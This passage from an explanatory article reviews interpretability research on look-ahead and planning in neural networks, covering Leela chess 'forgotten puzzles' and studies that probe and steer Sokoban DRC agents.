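*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* investigates such failures by reading a move from every layer. The method, called the logit lens, sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes what remains to the normal output stage. This gives a probability for each legal move, as if the network had stopped at that layer. The early outputs can be read as moves, but they play weakly. In a tournament among these versions, the one read after layer 10 reached a rating of 1082, the one from the penultimate layer 1670, and the full network 2268.

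A "forgotten" puzzle is one in which the correct first move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. The study applied nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, but kept the forgotten puzzles instead of the solved ones. It also required Leela to find the player's remaining moves once the earlier ones had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones selected in the usual way.

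A correct move at an earlier layer could be luck, or a crude liking for checks and captures, since each puzzle gets many chances to qualify. The study therefore repeated the three original tests on the forgotten puzzles, and all three signatures reappeared:

- **Patching:** The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, it exceeded the 95th percentile of the effects of patching a random square.
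- **Ablation:** Cutting L12H12's connection between the third and first moves' target squares lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6%, it had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together.
- **Probing:** A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on random networks also did worse on the forgotten ones.

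The effects of the first two interventions were somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles, partly because the correct move had less probability to lose. The tests make it unlikely that look-ahead had simply failed to occur, but it is less clear whether look-ahead produced the earlier solution. In 2,068 puzzles, the patching test detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked top at the penultimate layer. Cutting the L12H12 connection displaced the correct move in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting the other 4,095 connections did so in 9.8%. Also cutting the matching connection in a second head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, because information can take other routes, but more than half of the solutions still have no demonstrated dependence on look-ahead.

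Leela's value output complicates the claim that the network had solved these puzzles internally. It gave the player an average winning chance of 21.6% on forgotten puzzles, against 63.0% on solved ones. After the correct move was played, the estimate for the forgotten puzzles rose to 75.6%. According to the study, the value output is trained on games Leela plays against itself, so it should reflect the moves Leela is likely to choose, including bad ones. That explains the low figure without implying that look-ahead failed. But we would also expect a low figure if the network had represented the right third move without working out that the line wins.

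### A preference for safe moves

Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* attributes this to a learned preference for safety. Such a preference would make sense in ordinary games, where giving up a piece is usually a mistake.

To measure it, the study borrowed terms from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older chess program. They score properties of a position such as the safety of a king or the threats against a player's pieces. For a term c and a layer ℓ, the layer's preference is

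Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)]

where s is the present position, s_m the position after move m, and π_ℓ(m) the probability that layer ℓ gives to m. The formula is the average change in c if one picks moves according to that layer. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, and the late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

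The study then steered the network against these preferences. The most effective intervention, at the penultimate layer, made the network give less weight to countering the opponent's threats. It restored the correct solution in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which had been used to choose the intervention. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that Leela had failed and failed 129 that Leela had solved. Steering in random directions helped far less.

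This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that steering uncovered solutions the network had already found, because with the same steering the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a network that plays more boldly will solve more of them whether or not it had found the answer earlier. The study's case is stronger in a further experiment, where steering in an early layer also recovered many forgotten puzzles, and about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log-odds appeared only in the final layer, where the override is concentrated. How the network implements the preference remains unknown.

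Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in their network. White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the mating move's lower figure to features that put too much weight on a defensive duty of White's g2 pawn. This is a single position, but they found it without using the logit lens or Stockfish's terms.

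Training on these positions would have pushed Leela towards the solutions, not away from them. For each forgotten puzzle, the study ran the tree search that generates Leela's training targets. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The final layer is also not generally harmful, because on solved puzzles the penultimate layer ranked the correct move first only 76.7% of the time.

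### What a sample of solved puzzles could not reveal

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles the network solved, so their data could not include a case where the representation of a future move was intact but the network chose a bad move. The data therefore cannot show that this kind of look-ahead leads to the right move.

The later work has otherwise upheld the original findings. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found the same signatures on solved puzzles with the unmodified network, which receives the history of the game. There seem to be no failed replications, but this study and Cruz's both built on Jenner and colleagues' code and examined the same Leela model. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran its causal tests on only one network.

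The forgotten puzzles also expose an ambiguity in Jenner and colleagues' working definition of look-ahead. In these puzzles, the representations of future moves are causally important because removing them lowers the probability of the correct move still further, but Leela plays a different move even with them intact. If look-ahead means using a future move to choose the present one, it is debatable whether a representation should count when it raises the probability of the correct move, but not enough for Leela to play it.

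The experiments on forgotten puzzles followed only the correct line and did not test whether Leela also represents what would happen after the quiet move it prefers. If it does, some of these failures may come from looking ahead along both lines and choosing the worse one, rather than from a general preference overruling look-ahead.

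## Sokoban: planning defined by behaviour

The chess studies defined look-ahead by what happens inside a network. Five years before the first of those studies, Guez and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind had defined planning by what an agent does. Their main test was Sokoban.

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with some boxes and an equal number of target squares. The player moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. To solve the level, the player must get every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and unless the corner is a target, the level is lost. Putting the nearest box on the nearest target may also block the only route for another box, and the player may not find out until many moves later.

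Guez and colleagues generated a million levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid whose outer squares are walls. They trained agents on 900,000 of these levels and tested them on the rest, so an agent could not succeed by memorising solutions. An agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and a fraction of a point for every step.

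### A network that computes several times per move

Researchers who wanted a network to plan had usually built some planning structure into it. One earlier agent, I2A, simulated possible futures with a learned model of the game. Another, ATreeC, arranged its computation as a search tree. Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan without that structure.

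The network is called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It keeps a list of activations for each square of the board, and convolutional layers update each square's list from the 3 × 3 block around it, using the same weights everywhere. The network is also recurrent, meaning it carries its activations from one move to the next as a kind of memory. A shortcut summarises the whole board and sends the summary to every square, because information would otherwise spread only a little further with each update.

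The network updates its memory several times before each move. These updates are called ticks. In the main version, DRC(3,3), three stacked layers run for three ticks:

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

i_t is the encoded picture of the board at move t, s_t is the memory after that move's computation, and f is one pass through the three layers, with the same weights each time. The network then outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. Training adjusts the weights so that the network earns more reward. Nothing in the network or its training requires it to predict the next board, so it has no built-in world model, though it might learn an equivalent.

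### Three signs of a planner

Guez and colleagues treated planning as "a property of the agent's interactions" and called their approach behaviourist. They said a planning agent should generalise to new situations with relative ease, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of extra thinking time.

The researchers expected a planner to generalise to new levels because it can work out a solution on the spot, whereas no network can store an answer for every possible layout. On unseen levels, DRC(3,3) did better than every alternative they tried, including those with planning structure built in.

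| Network | Planning structure | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates futures | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM, recurrent but without a layout of squares | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 1% | 57% |

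I2A's developers had reported 90%, and Guez and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in training. DRC(3,3) also performed well with more boxes than it had trained on. With seven boxes, its success rate fell by 3.5%. The rate fell by 18.5% for DRC(1,1), a version with one layer and one tick, and by a reported 34% for I2A.

An agent that plans should be able to learn from little data, because the rules of a game are often easier to learn than the value of every position. When Guez and colleagues trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels, while DRC(1,1) did 33.5% worse. The data was limited only in the number of distinct levels, since the agents replayed them many times.

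Both results show that DRC is an unusually good learner, but they don't distinguish planners from other agents. Guez and colleagues set no success rate above which an agent counts as planning. The ResNet, which starts its computation from scratch at every move, solved 96% of new levels, and a reader who takes 99% as a sign of planning has no obvious reason not to count 96% as well.

In a sharper test, Guez and colleagues gave trained agents extra thinking time by making them stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board doesn't change during these steps, but each one gives DRC(3,3) three more ticks to update its memory. The share of medium-difficulty levels it solved rose by about 5%. The simpler LSTM did not improve, so recurrent networks don't automatically benefit from extra time.

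The choice of levels probably helped. To find medium levels, Guez and colleagues generated new ones and kept those that a DRC(1,1) agent, its memory wiped at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts. This favours levels where carrying computation over from one step to the next helps, much as the chess filters favoured positions that a weak network got wrong. An agent that already solves 99% of ordinary levels has almost no room to improve on them.

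A DRC network could play well without repeating the same ticks. A version with nine different layers and one tick, DRC(9,1), learned more slowly at first but overtook DRC(3,3) when both trained on medium levels, reaching 94% against 91.5%. DRC(9,1) solved 80% of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes of computing. A hand-written tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% of them but took ten hours.

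### More thinking, with mixed results

In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) trained and publicly released a new DRC(3,3) network with 1.29 million parameters. It solved 99.3% of ordinary levels. On 50,000 medium levels, its success rate rose from 76.6% without thinking steps to 81.3% with six. This gain was close to the original one, and more steps did not raise the success rate further.

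Thinking steps helped on average, but they made the agent do worse on some levels. With six thinking steps, it newly solved 6.87% of the levels but failed 2.23% that it had solved without them. On another 19% it found a better-scoring solution, and on 5% a worse one. A procedure that replaced its current plan only when it found a better one would not do worse with more steps, though an approximate planner might.

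The gain appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps, then kept growing on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues computed shortest solutions with A\*, a standard search algorithm. These solutions tended to be longer for levels that required more thinking steps. But the number of positions A\* had to examine was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps the network needed. The researchers suggest that the network and A\* use different rules of thumb.

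Without thinking steps, the agent began one level by pushing a convenient box one square to the right. It then went back for a second box, but by then a third could no longer reach its target. When given six thinking steps, it dealt with the second box first and solved the level. The same tendency appeared across the levels that it solved only with thinking time, which made it take longer to place each of the first three boxes. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the study, describes the network as greedy by default and thinking time as the remedy.

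### Walking in circles

The agent also sometimes walks around and returns to where it started without moving a box. This looks wasteful, because the agent lost 0.1 points for each step in the replication. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspected that the agent was pacing to gain time for computation.

They found 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels. Most began within the first five steps, when the agent has had the least time to compute, and making the agent think for six steps removed about 75% of these early cycles. The researchers then replaced individual cycles, wherever they occurred, with the same number of thinking steps. In 82% of cases, the agent did not start another cycle for at least that many steps afterwards. On at least 60% of levels, it then played exactly as it had after the original cycle, for at least 30 steps.

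This is good evidence that computation during a cycle can do the same work as computation while standing still, but weaker evidence for their suggestion that the network paces deliberately. A probe trained to detect when the agent was in a cycle scored only 31% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, against 12.8% for always answering yes. They conclude that the network probably doesn't represent being in a cycle.

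The agent may instead set off before it has settled on a route. In a level the researchers built with two equally good routes, it took three steps to the right, came back and went left. Extra time would also remove such false starts, even if the network had not learned to walk in circles to think. Under either explanation, the network keeps computing while it walks, which is enough to meet the behavioural definition.

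### What the probes predicted

In a revised version of the paper, from 2025, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues looked inside the network. They object that Guez and colleagues never made precise what planning meant, and they trained linear probes for several specific quantities:

- **Box directions:** for each square, the direction in which a box will next move off it, if one will.
- **Agent directions:** for each square, the direction in which the agent will next leave it, if it will.
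- **Next box:** which box the agent will move next.
- **Next target:** which target the agent will next put a box on.

The first two can describe a whole route, because each square on it gets an arrow, but they don't specify when the agent will reach each square. The probe for box directions reached an F1 score of about 84%. During cycles, its score rose by 1.40 percentage points per step, compared with 0.84 at similar times in levels where the agent wasn't in a cycle. This supports the link between cycles and computation, though it doesn't show why the agent paces.

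To test whether the network uses these representations, the researchers steered it with the probes' directions. In the level with two equally good routes, setting the agent directions on the first step made the agent follow the chosen route without turning back. In a nearly empty level, they steered the agent for four steps to push a box along a roundabout route. The agent followed that route during those steps, then switched to a shorter one as soon as the steering stopped.

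The route experiment is more persuasive than the one in the nearly empty level, because a single intervention at the start controlled several later moves. In the nearly empty level, steering might have acted only on each immediate move. The agent's return to a shorter route suggests that it keeps revising its plan based on the current board, but the levels were built for these demonstrations. In general, box directions influenced behaviour considerably more than agent directions, which seemed to matter mainly when the box directions left the choice open.

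None of this shows that the network searches. Its estimate of future reward could have depended on separate values for competing plans, so the researchers probed each square for these values, but they found no sign of them. They inspected the probe's output only by eye and report low confidence in their negative result for explicit search.

### What a behavioural definition lets through

Guez and colleagues could apply the same tests to any agent because they did not have to guess what form a plan would take. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues later recommended this network for study because it was small and performed better when given extra thinking steps. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) have since partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network of this kind.

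However, an agent can pass the tests without planning. Suppose a network has learned thousands of rules about local arrangements of walls and boxes, such as which box to move first when two stand side by side in a corridor. The rules often conflict, and the network needs several ticks to bring in information from distant squares and choose a move. It would generalise to new levels made of familiar arrangements and play better with more ticks, but it need not represent any future move. Bush and colleagues raise this objection, asking whether DRC's behaviour comes from complex learned heuristics. They answer it by examining the network's internal activity, and find that the plans they decode improve during thinking steps.

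In a reply of sorts, Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition should deny that a deep network is effectively planning if it has been trained on examples to emulate a planning process almost perfectly. If only performance matters, it is hard to see why it should. But the argument applies to near-perfect imitation, and a gain of about 5% on selected levels is far from showing that.

The commenter on the chess study wanted to use unfamiliar cases to tell look-ahead from learned patterns. DRC's results on unfamiliar Sokoban levels were mixed. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested it on levels made for human players, many of them much larger than those it had trained on. It solved one level only after 128 thinking steps, which would be hard to explain as a fixed reaction to the opening position. But it solved another with 16 or fewer thinking steps and failed it with 32 or more. In a third,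 it kept trying to put two boxes on the same target.

Guez and colleagues went beyond behaviour and made claims about the inside of the network. They conclude that their results suggest the networks "learn an algorithm for approximate planning" and that the agent appears to compute its plan over many steps. Their experiments make these claims plausible, but cannot show what the algorithm is or whether it contains a plan.

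The thinking-time test can also miss planning in a network without memory. A ResNet has no memory to update, so it gains nothing from standing still. But when Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained their box-direction probe on a ResNet, the probe scored 84.5%, about the same as on DRC, and could predict moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. The ResNet seems to work out its future moves afresh at every step, across its layers. They did not report steering the ResNet, so it may not use what the probe reads. If it does plan, it does all of its planning within a single move, so extra thinking steps cannot reveal it.

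## Sokoban: planning defined as forming, evaluating and following a plan

Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC agent to find out whether it plans or only applies a large stock of learned rules. They defined planning in more detail than the chess researchers or Guez and colleagues had.

### A definition that a model-free agent could meet

The usual definition of planning in reinforcement learning requires an explicit world model, so it would have ruled out a model-free agent before anyone examined it. Bush and colleagues therefore still required the agent to predict the consequences of its actions, but not to do so in any particular way.

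They call a plan a sequence of potential future actions. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They turned each condition into something they could look for:

| Condition | What they expected of a planner | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms plans | Its activations represent future actions or their effects on the board | Linear probes |
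| It evaluates them | It avoids bad plans or improves them | Inspection of the decoded plans as they develop |
| They influence what it does | A change to the represented plan changes its behaviour | Steering with the probes' directions |

The tests for forming and following plans give numbers to compare with a control, but the test for evaluating plans relies mainly on looking at pictures.

Bush and colleagues argue that their definition is very similar to the ones used in classical AI, neuroscience and reinforcement learning, except that it leaves out a world model. But these fields disagree about whether a planner has to compare outcomes or only reach a goal. The three conditions fit either reading, and the evidence is much better for one than for the other.

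### Two arrows for every square

A definition of this kind does not say what a plan would look like in a network's activations. For that the team needed a guess about Sokoban. What happens on a square at the next move depends only on that square and the ones near it, so they expected the agent to plan in terms of individual squares. They proposed two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will enter the square again before the level ends and, if so, from which direction it will do so next.
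- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square before the level ends and, if so, in which direction the next such push will go.

Each concept gives every square one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never. A nine-square board is enough to show how this works.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | empty | empty | target |
| **Middle** | agent | box | empty |
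| **Bottom** | empty | empty | empty |

The shortest solution takes four moves. The agent steps right, which pushes the box to the right-hand edge. It then goes down and right to get underneath the box, and steps up to push it onto the target. If the agent is going to play this way, the labels at the start are:

| Square | The agent will next enter it | A box will next leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | from the left | to the right |
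| Middle right | from below | upwards |
| Bottom centre | from above | never |
| Bottom right | from the left | never |
| The other five | never | never |

After the first move, both labels of the centre square change to "never", because neither the agent nor a box will pass through it again. The other labels stay as they were.

The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could assign them only after the agent had finished the level. A probe that predicts the labels is therefore predicting the agent's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the agent considers a route and then drops it, a probe that correctly reads the dropped route will have that reading counted as an error. High scores can show that the network represents the plan it will carry out, but not that it considered any others.

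The labels also don't form a sequence, although the team defined a plan as one. On the small board, you can recover the order of the moves by starting from the agent and following the arrows. On a full board, with several boxes left to push and paths that cross, the arrows often don't determine the order. The team was therefore looking for something a little looser than the plan they had defined.

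### Reading the arrows

The agent was a DRC(3,3) with the usual three layers and three ticks per move. It played on 8 × 8 boards and received a code for the contents of each square instead of a picture. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

Each layer holds 32 activations for every square. The smallest probe takes only those 32 numbers as input and has one weight per number for each of the five labels, for a total of 160 parameters. A larger version takes the activations from the surrounding 3 × 3 block and has 1,440 parameters. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on about 107,000 positions from 3,000 episodes and tested them on about 26,000 positions from 1,000 others. As a baseline, they trained probes of the same form on the contents of the board.

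Most squares carry the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. The team therefore used a separate F1 score for each label:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the probe's answers with that label that are correct, and R is the share of squares with that label that the probe finds. Someone who never answers "up" gets an F1 of 0 for "up", however rare the label is. The one-square probes scored as follows on the network's third layer:

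| Label | Agent direction, from the network | Agent direction, from the board | Box direction, from the network | Box direction, from the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Up | 0.84 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Down | 0.83 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Left | 0.80 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Right | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The gap is very large, but the one-square baseline lacked the information to predict where the box would go. Its input showed whether its square held a wall or a box, and nothing about the rest of the board. When it predicted "right", it was correct 27% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among four directions.

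The larger probes make a fairer comparison. Given a 3 × 3 block of the board, the baseline scored 0.33 to 0.35 on the four directions for the agent and 0.40 to 0.42 for boxes. Given the same block of the third layer, the probes scored 0.87 for the agent and at least 0.92 for boxes. The network has evidently brought information from distant squares to where it is needed, since a probe this simple could hardly have worked out the routes itself.

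The comparison also tests the probes' assumption that the agent stores information about a square at the matching place in its activations. If the agent had spread the information over neighbouring places, the larger probe should have done far better than the smaller one. Averaged over the five labels, the score for the agent's direction rose only from 0.85 to 0.90, while the baseline's doubled from 0.23 to 0.46. Blocks of 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 squares added little more. No similar comparison tested the assumption that the agent stores this information linearly.

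The scores don't single out these two concepts either. The team also tried the direction in which the agent will next leave a square, which Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used in their own probes, and the direction from which a box will next arrive. One-square probes could read these only somewhat less well. All four concepts describe the same routes, so a network that represents one will contain a good deal of information about the others.

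### The list of moves that the probes did not find

A list of upcoming actions would fit the definition more literally than a map of arrows does, but the probes that Bush and colleagues trained to read such a list did only slightly better than probes trained on the board itself. An action several steps ahead doesn't belong to a particular square, so each probe had to read all 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 activations in a layer. With five possible actions, including standing still, that takes 10,240 parameters.

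The probes did poorly even though the arrows show where the agent will go, because a linear probe only computes a weighted sum and can't follow a path from square to square. On the small board, to find out that the second action is "down", you have to locate the agent, see which neighbouring square it will enter, and then look for the arrow that leads on from there. Each step depends on the result of the one before. Bush and colleagues add that the arrows usually show several paths without making clear which the agent will take first. They suspect that the probes' slight advantage over the baseline came from information in the arrows that can be extracted without following them.

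A team that defined a plan as such a list could have reported that the agent had no plan. The wording of the three conditions would not have prevented this mistake, because "a sequence of potential future actions" describes the list better than it describes the arrows. Bush and colleagues avoided it because they had thought separately about what form a plan would take in a network whose activations are laid out like the board. They also allowed a plan to consist of the effects of actions, such as box movements, as well as the actions themselves.

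### Routes that grow from both ends

Once a one-square probe works, one can apply it to all 64 squares after every tick and draw the arrows on the board. The arrows mostly join into paths, which tend to lead from particular boxes to particular targets. The paths often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle. The boxes' routes contain fewer mistakes than the agent's, which suggests to Bush and colleagues that the agent works out the box routes first and fits its own movements around them.

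On levels the team built by hand to make the plans easy to see, some routes start at a box and grow from tick to tick until they reach a target. Others start at a target and grow backwards towards a box. Sometimes two such pieces meet, and often several routes grow during the same tick.

This resembles bidirectional search, a standard algorithm that searches from the start and the goal at once until the two searches meet. With b options at each step and a solution of d steps, a search from one end may have to examine bᵈ sequences, while two searches of half the length examine about 2bᵈᐟ². For three options and ten steps, that is 486 sequences instead of 59,049. The network doesn't examine sequences one at a time, so it would save less, but a route that grows from both ends should still be complete in about half as many ticks.

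The definition gave the team no reason to expect this pattern. Its three conditions don't mention the order in which an agent builds a plan, and most planning agents that people have designed only search forward. The team could see the pattern because the concept it chose produces a map of arrows, which shows where a route first appears, as a list of actions would not. The evidence is limited to five examples each of routes growing from boxes, from targets and in parallel, and the team doesn't report how often the agent builds routes in these ways. Taufeeque and colleagues later looked for the same pattern in a DRC network's weights.

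The term "search" can also mislead, because for the chess networks it means comparing several lines before choosing one. An agent can extend a single route from both ends without comparing it with any others.

#### Fifteen extra ticks

To measure how the plans develop, the team made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. After each tick, they compared the decoded arrows with what the agent later did. The average F1 score rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts in all three layers.

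The score measures how well the plan matches the agent's later behaviour, though Bush and colleagues read it as a measure of how good the plan is. The score would rise in the same way for an agent that gradually settled on a bad plan and followed it. But this agent solves nearly all ordinary levels, so its later behaviour is usually a solution, and on average the two readings largely agree.

A more specific test used levels where a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and another target at the far end. Pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target earns a point but seals the corridor, so the agent has to push that box out of the way instead. If the agent discovers this by extending a route back from the far end, it should need more time when the corridor is longer.

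As expected, the agent needed more thinking steps when corridors were longer. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed none for corridors of two squares, one for the next length up, two for ten squares and three for 14. In the 14-square examples, the decoded route extends gradually back along the corridor from the far end, and the plan for the nearby box changes once the route reaches the entrance.

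The delay grows with the length of the path, which is hard to explain unless the computation in some way follows the path. The time information takes to cross the board from neighbour to neighbour doesn't seem enough to explain it, because a corridor of 14 squares has to bend to fit on an 8 × 8 board, where no two squares are more than seven rows or columns apart.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

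To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route. In one set, the agent had to walk to the part of the board with the boxes. In the other, three boxes stood next to their targets, and the agent could push the fourth along either route. The team designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each level by rotating and reflecting it. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

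At every step, the researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of the squares on the short route. They also added an arrow to one square at the start of the long route until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random directions of similar size.

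| Layer | Agent's path: probe directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box's path: probe directions | Box's path: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These are averages over five probes or five random directions. The random directions did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely. In the third layer, the standard deviation for the agent's path was 38 percentage points, so at least one random direction must have worked most of the time. Perhaps a disturbance on the short route is sometimes enough to turn the agent away, whatever its direction. The result for boxes in the third layer is the most convincing in the table, because random directions almost never worked there. For boxes in the first layer, the probe's directions had a much smaller advantage over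 random ones.

When the team left out the "never" marks and used only the arrow, the interventions succeeded less often, and the success rate fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's. The high rates for the agent's path therefore depended heavily on blocking the short route with "never" marks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding squares it doesn't expect to enter, and plans box routes more by extending arrows.

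Even so, the researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, and the agent had to find the rest. The arrows they decoded after four steps usually show a new path that continues beyond the marked square. Together with the agent's behaviour, the arrows on the untouched squares are good evidence that the third condition holds. The arrow on the marked square is not evidence, because the direction the researchers added there came from the same probe they used for decoding.

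The team also compared 50 stages of the agent's early training, a million steps apart. The arrows became readable during the same period that the agent began to benefit from thinking steps. We would expect this if thinking steps improve the arrows, but many abilities develop early in training, so the steering results are stronger evidence.

### Whether the agent evaluates its plans

In their main text, Bush and colleagues write that the agent "appears to" evaluate its plans and that their examples are "suggestive" of this. Their conference slides list "evaluates intermediate plans" among the findings without qualification.

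The evidence consists mostly of levels in which the decoded plan changes for an apparent reason. In one level, the arrows after the first tick lead a box down a corridor to a nearby target. This is the shortest route, but the box would block the corridor, so the agent could not get behind it to push it further or reach another box. A few ticks later, the arrows show a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, the arrows at first lead two boxes to the same target. Only one of the boxes can reach a different target, and within five ticks the arrows lead that box elsewhere.

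The study contains five examples of each kind, all on hand-made levels. A sceptic could say that any network that improves its answer over several ticks will pass through worse answers first, and that an observer who knows the flaws in those answers will interpret the improvement as the network detecting them. The examples can't rule this out, and they would be more persuasive with a count of how often the agent corrects a bad route and how often it follows one.

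The levels with walls that appear or disappear come closer to an experiment. In five levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall that blocked the agent's planned route after it had begun to play, and in all five the arrows shifted to another route over the following steps. In five more, they removed a wall to open a shorter route. The agent switched to the shorter route in three of these and kept to the old one in two. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for improvements.

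Ten levels is a very small sample, but the difference is what one would expect from an agent that checks whether a route works and doesn't reliably check whether another would be better. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists findings about planning in such agents, including that the agent revises its plan when the current route is "infeasible or inferior". The evidence that it revises infeasible plans is considerably better than the evidence that it revises inferior ones.

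The network still forms routes from boxes to targets when the board has no agent to push the boxes. In some of these levels, it later drops the finished plan and represents none. The team takes the routes as a sign of a general procedure for connecting boxes with targets. They could equally mean that the procedure doesn't always check whether anyone can carry out the plan, though a network may behave unpredictably on input so unlike its training data.

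#### Changing a later step to see what happens to an earlier one

The best evidence for evaluation comes from an experiment that Bush and colleagues present mainly as a test of influence. They built 200 more levels with the corridor trap. Without thinking steps, the agent solved none, pushing the nearby box onto the target at the mouth of the corridor every time. With thinking steps, it solved the vast majority.

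The researchers then tried to replace the thinking time with a single arrow. They added the direction that represents the agent stepping into the corridor to the square at the corridor's mouth. This arrow doesn't specify what happens to the nearby box, but if the network checks whether the parts of its plan fit together, it should detect that a box on that square would be in the way and push the box aside. This intervention was highly successful in the second layer. When they instead marked the box to be pushed aside, the intervention worked no better than random directions in the second layer, but much better than the corridor arrow in the third. They infer that the network detects conflicts between its plans in the second layer or between the second and third, and updates the box routes after that.

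Here, changing the representation of a later step changed the choice of an earlier one, which the pictures alone could not establish. It is less certain what the network computes in between. It may predict that the box will seal the corridor and make the level unsolvable, or it may apply a narrower rule, such as not pushing a box onto a square that the agent is about to enter. Under the three conditions, even the narrower rule can count as predicting consequences, because it depends on where the box would end up.

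Whether the agent meets the second condition therefore depends on what evaluation requires. If it only has to detect when a route fails or two routes conflict, and then change its plan, the evidence is reasonably good. In an appendix, however, Bush and colleagues say that the agent must arrive at its plan by evaluating different possible plans. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues similarly require a search algorithm to consider many plans and pick the best by some criterion. The experiments show the agent replacing one route with another, but not scoring several routes and choosing the highest-scoring one. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had probed their own DRC network for the values of competing plans and found no evidence of them.

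### Other networks and another game

The agent's structure suits Sokoban unusually well, since it keeps a set of activations for each square and updates them several times per move. To see whether planning depends on this structure, Bush and colleagues applied the same procedure to other networks. A DRC with nine layers and one tick also represented both concepts, but only in some of its later layers. The arrows for boxes were clearest in layers six to eight, and the arrows for the agent in layers eight and nine.

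Bush and colleagues also tested a ResNet with 24 blocks and no memory. The probes' predictions of box routes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and their predictions of the agent's own path up to about the sixteenth, as if the network planned the box routes first. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had found that a ResNet's activations predict box movements, but did not report whether the network uses that information. Bush and colleagues successfully steered their ResNet in both types of level when they intervened in the first block. The probes were more accurate in later blocks, so a plan is not necessarily easiest to change in the block where it is easiest to read. The team suggests that the network forms a plan early and then refines it.

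The team also tested the definition outside Sokoban, in Mini PacMan. In this game, an agent walks through a maze eating food while ghosts chase it, and it can briefly eat the ghosts after swallowing a power pill. The team trained a DRC(3,3) on the game and probed it for the direction from which the agent would next enter each square. They found little evidence that the network represented this direction. After some experimenting, they got better results with a version of the concept that covers only the next 16 steps.

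The original concept may fail here because it covers the rest of the episode. In this game the agent has to visit nearly every square, the food comes back once it has all been eaten, and the agent's path depends on where the ghosts go. The shorter horizon fits the game better, but the team found it by trial and error, and they are not sure how to interpret the result. The network may store only which squares the agent will visit soon, or it may also store the directions, spread over several neighbouring places. The decoded paths also tend to run towards a pill or a ghost that the agent can eat, with no fixed length, so the team concluded that even the 16-step concept is only a correlate of what the agent plans with.

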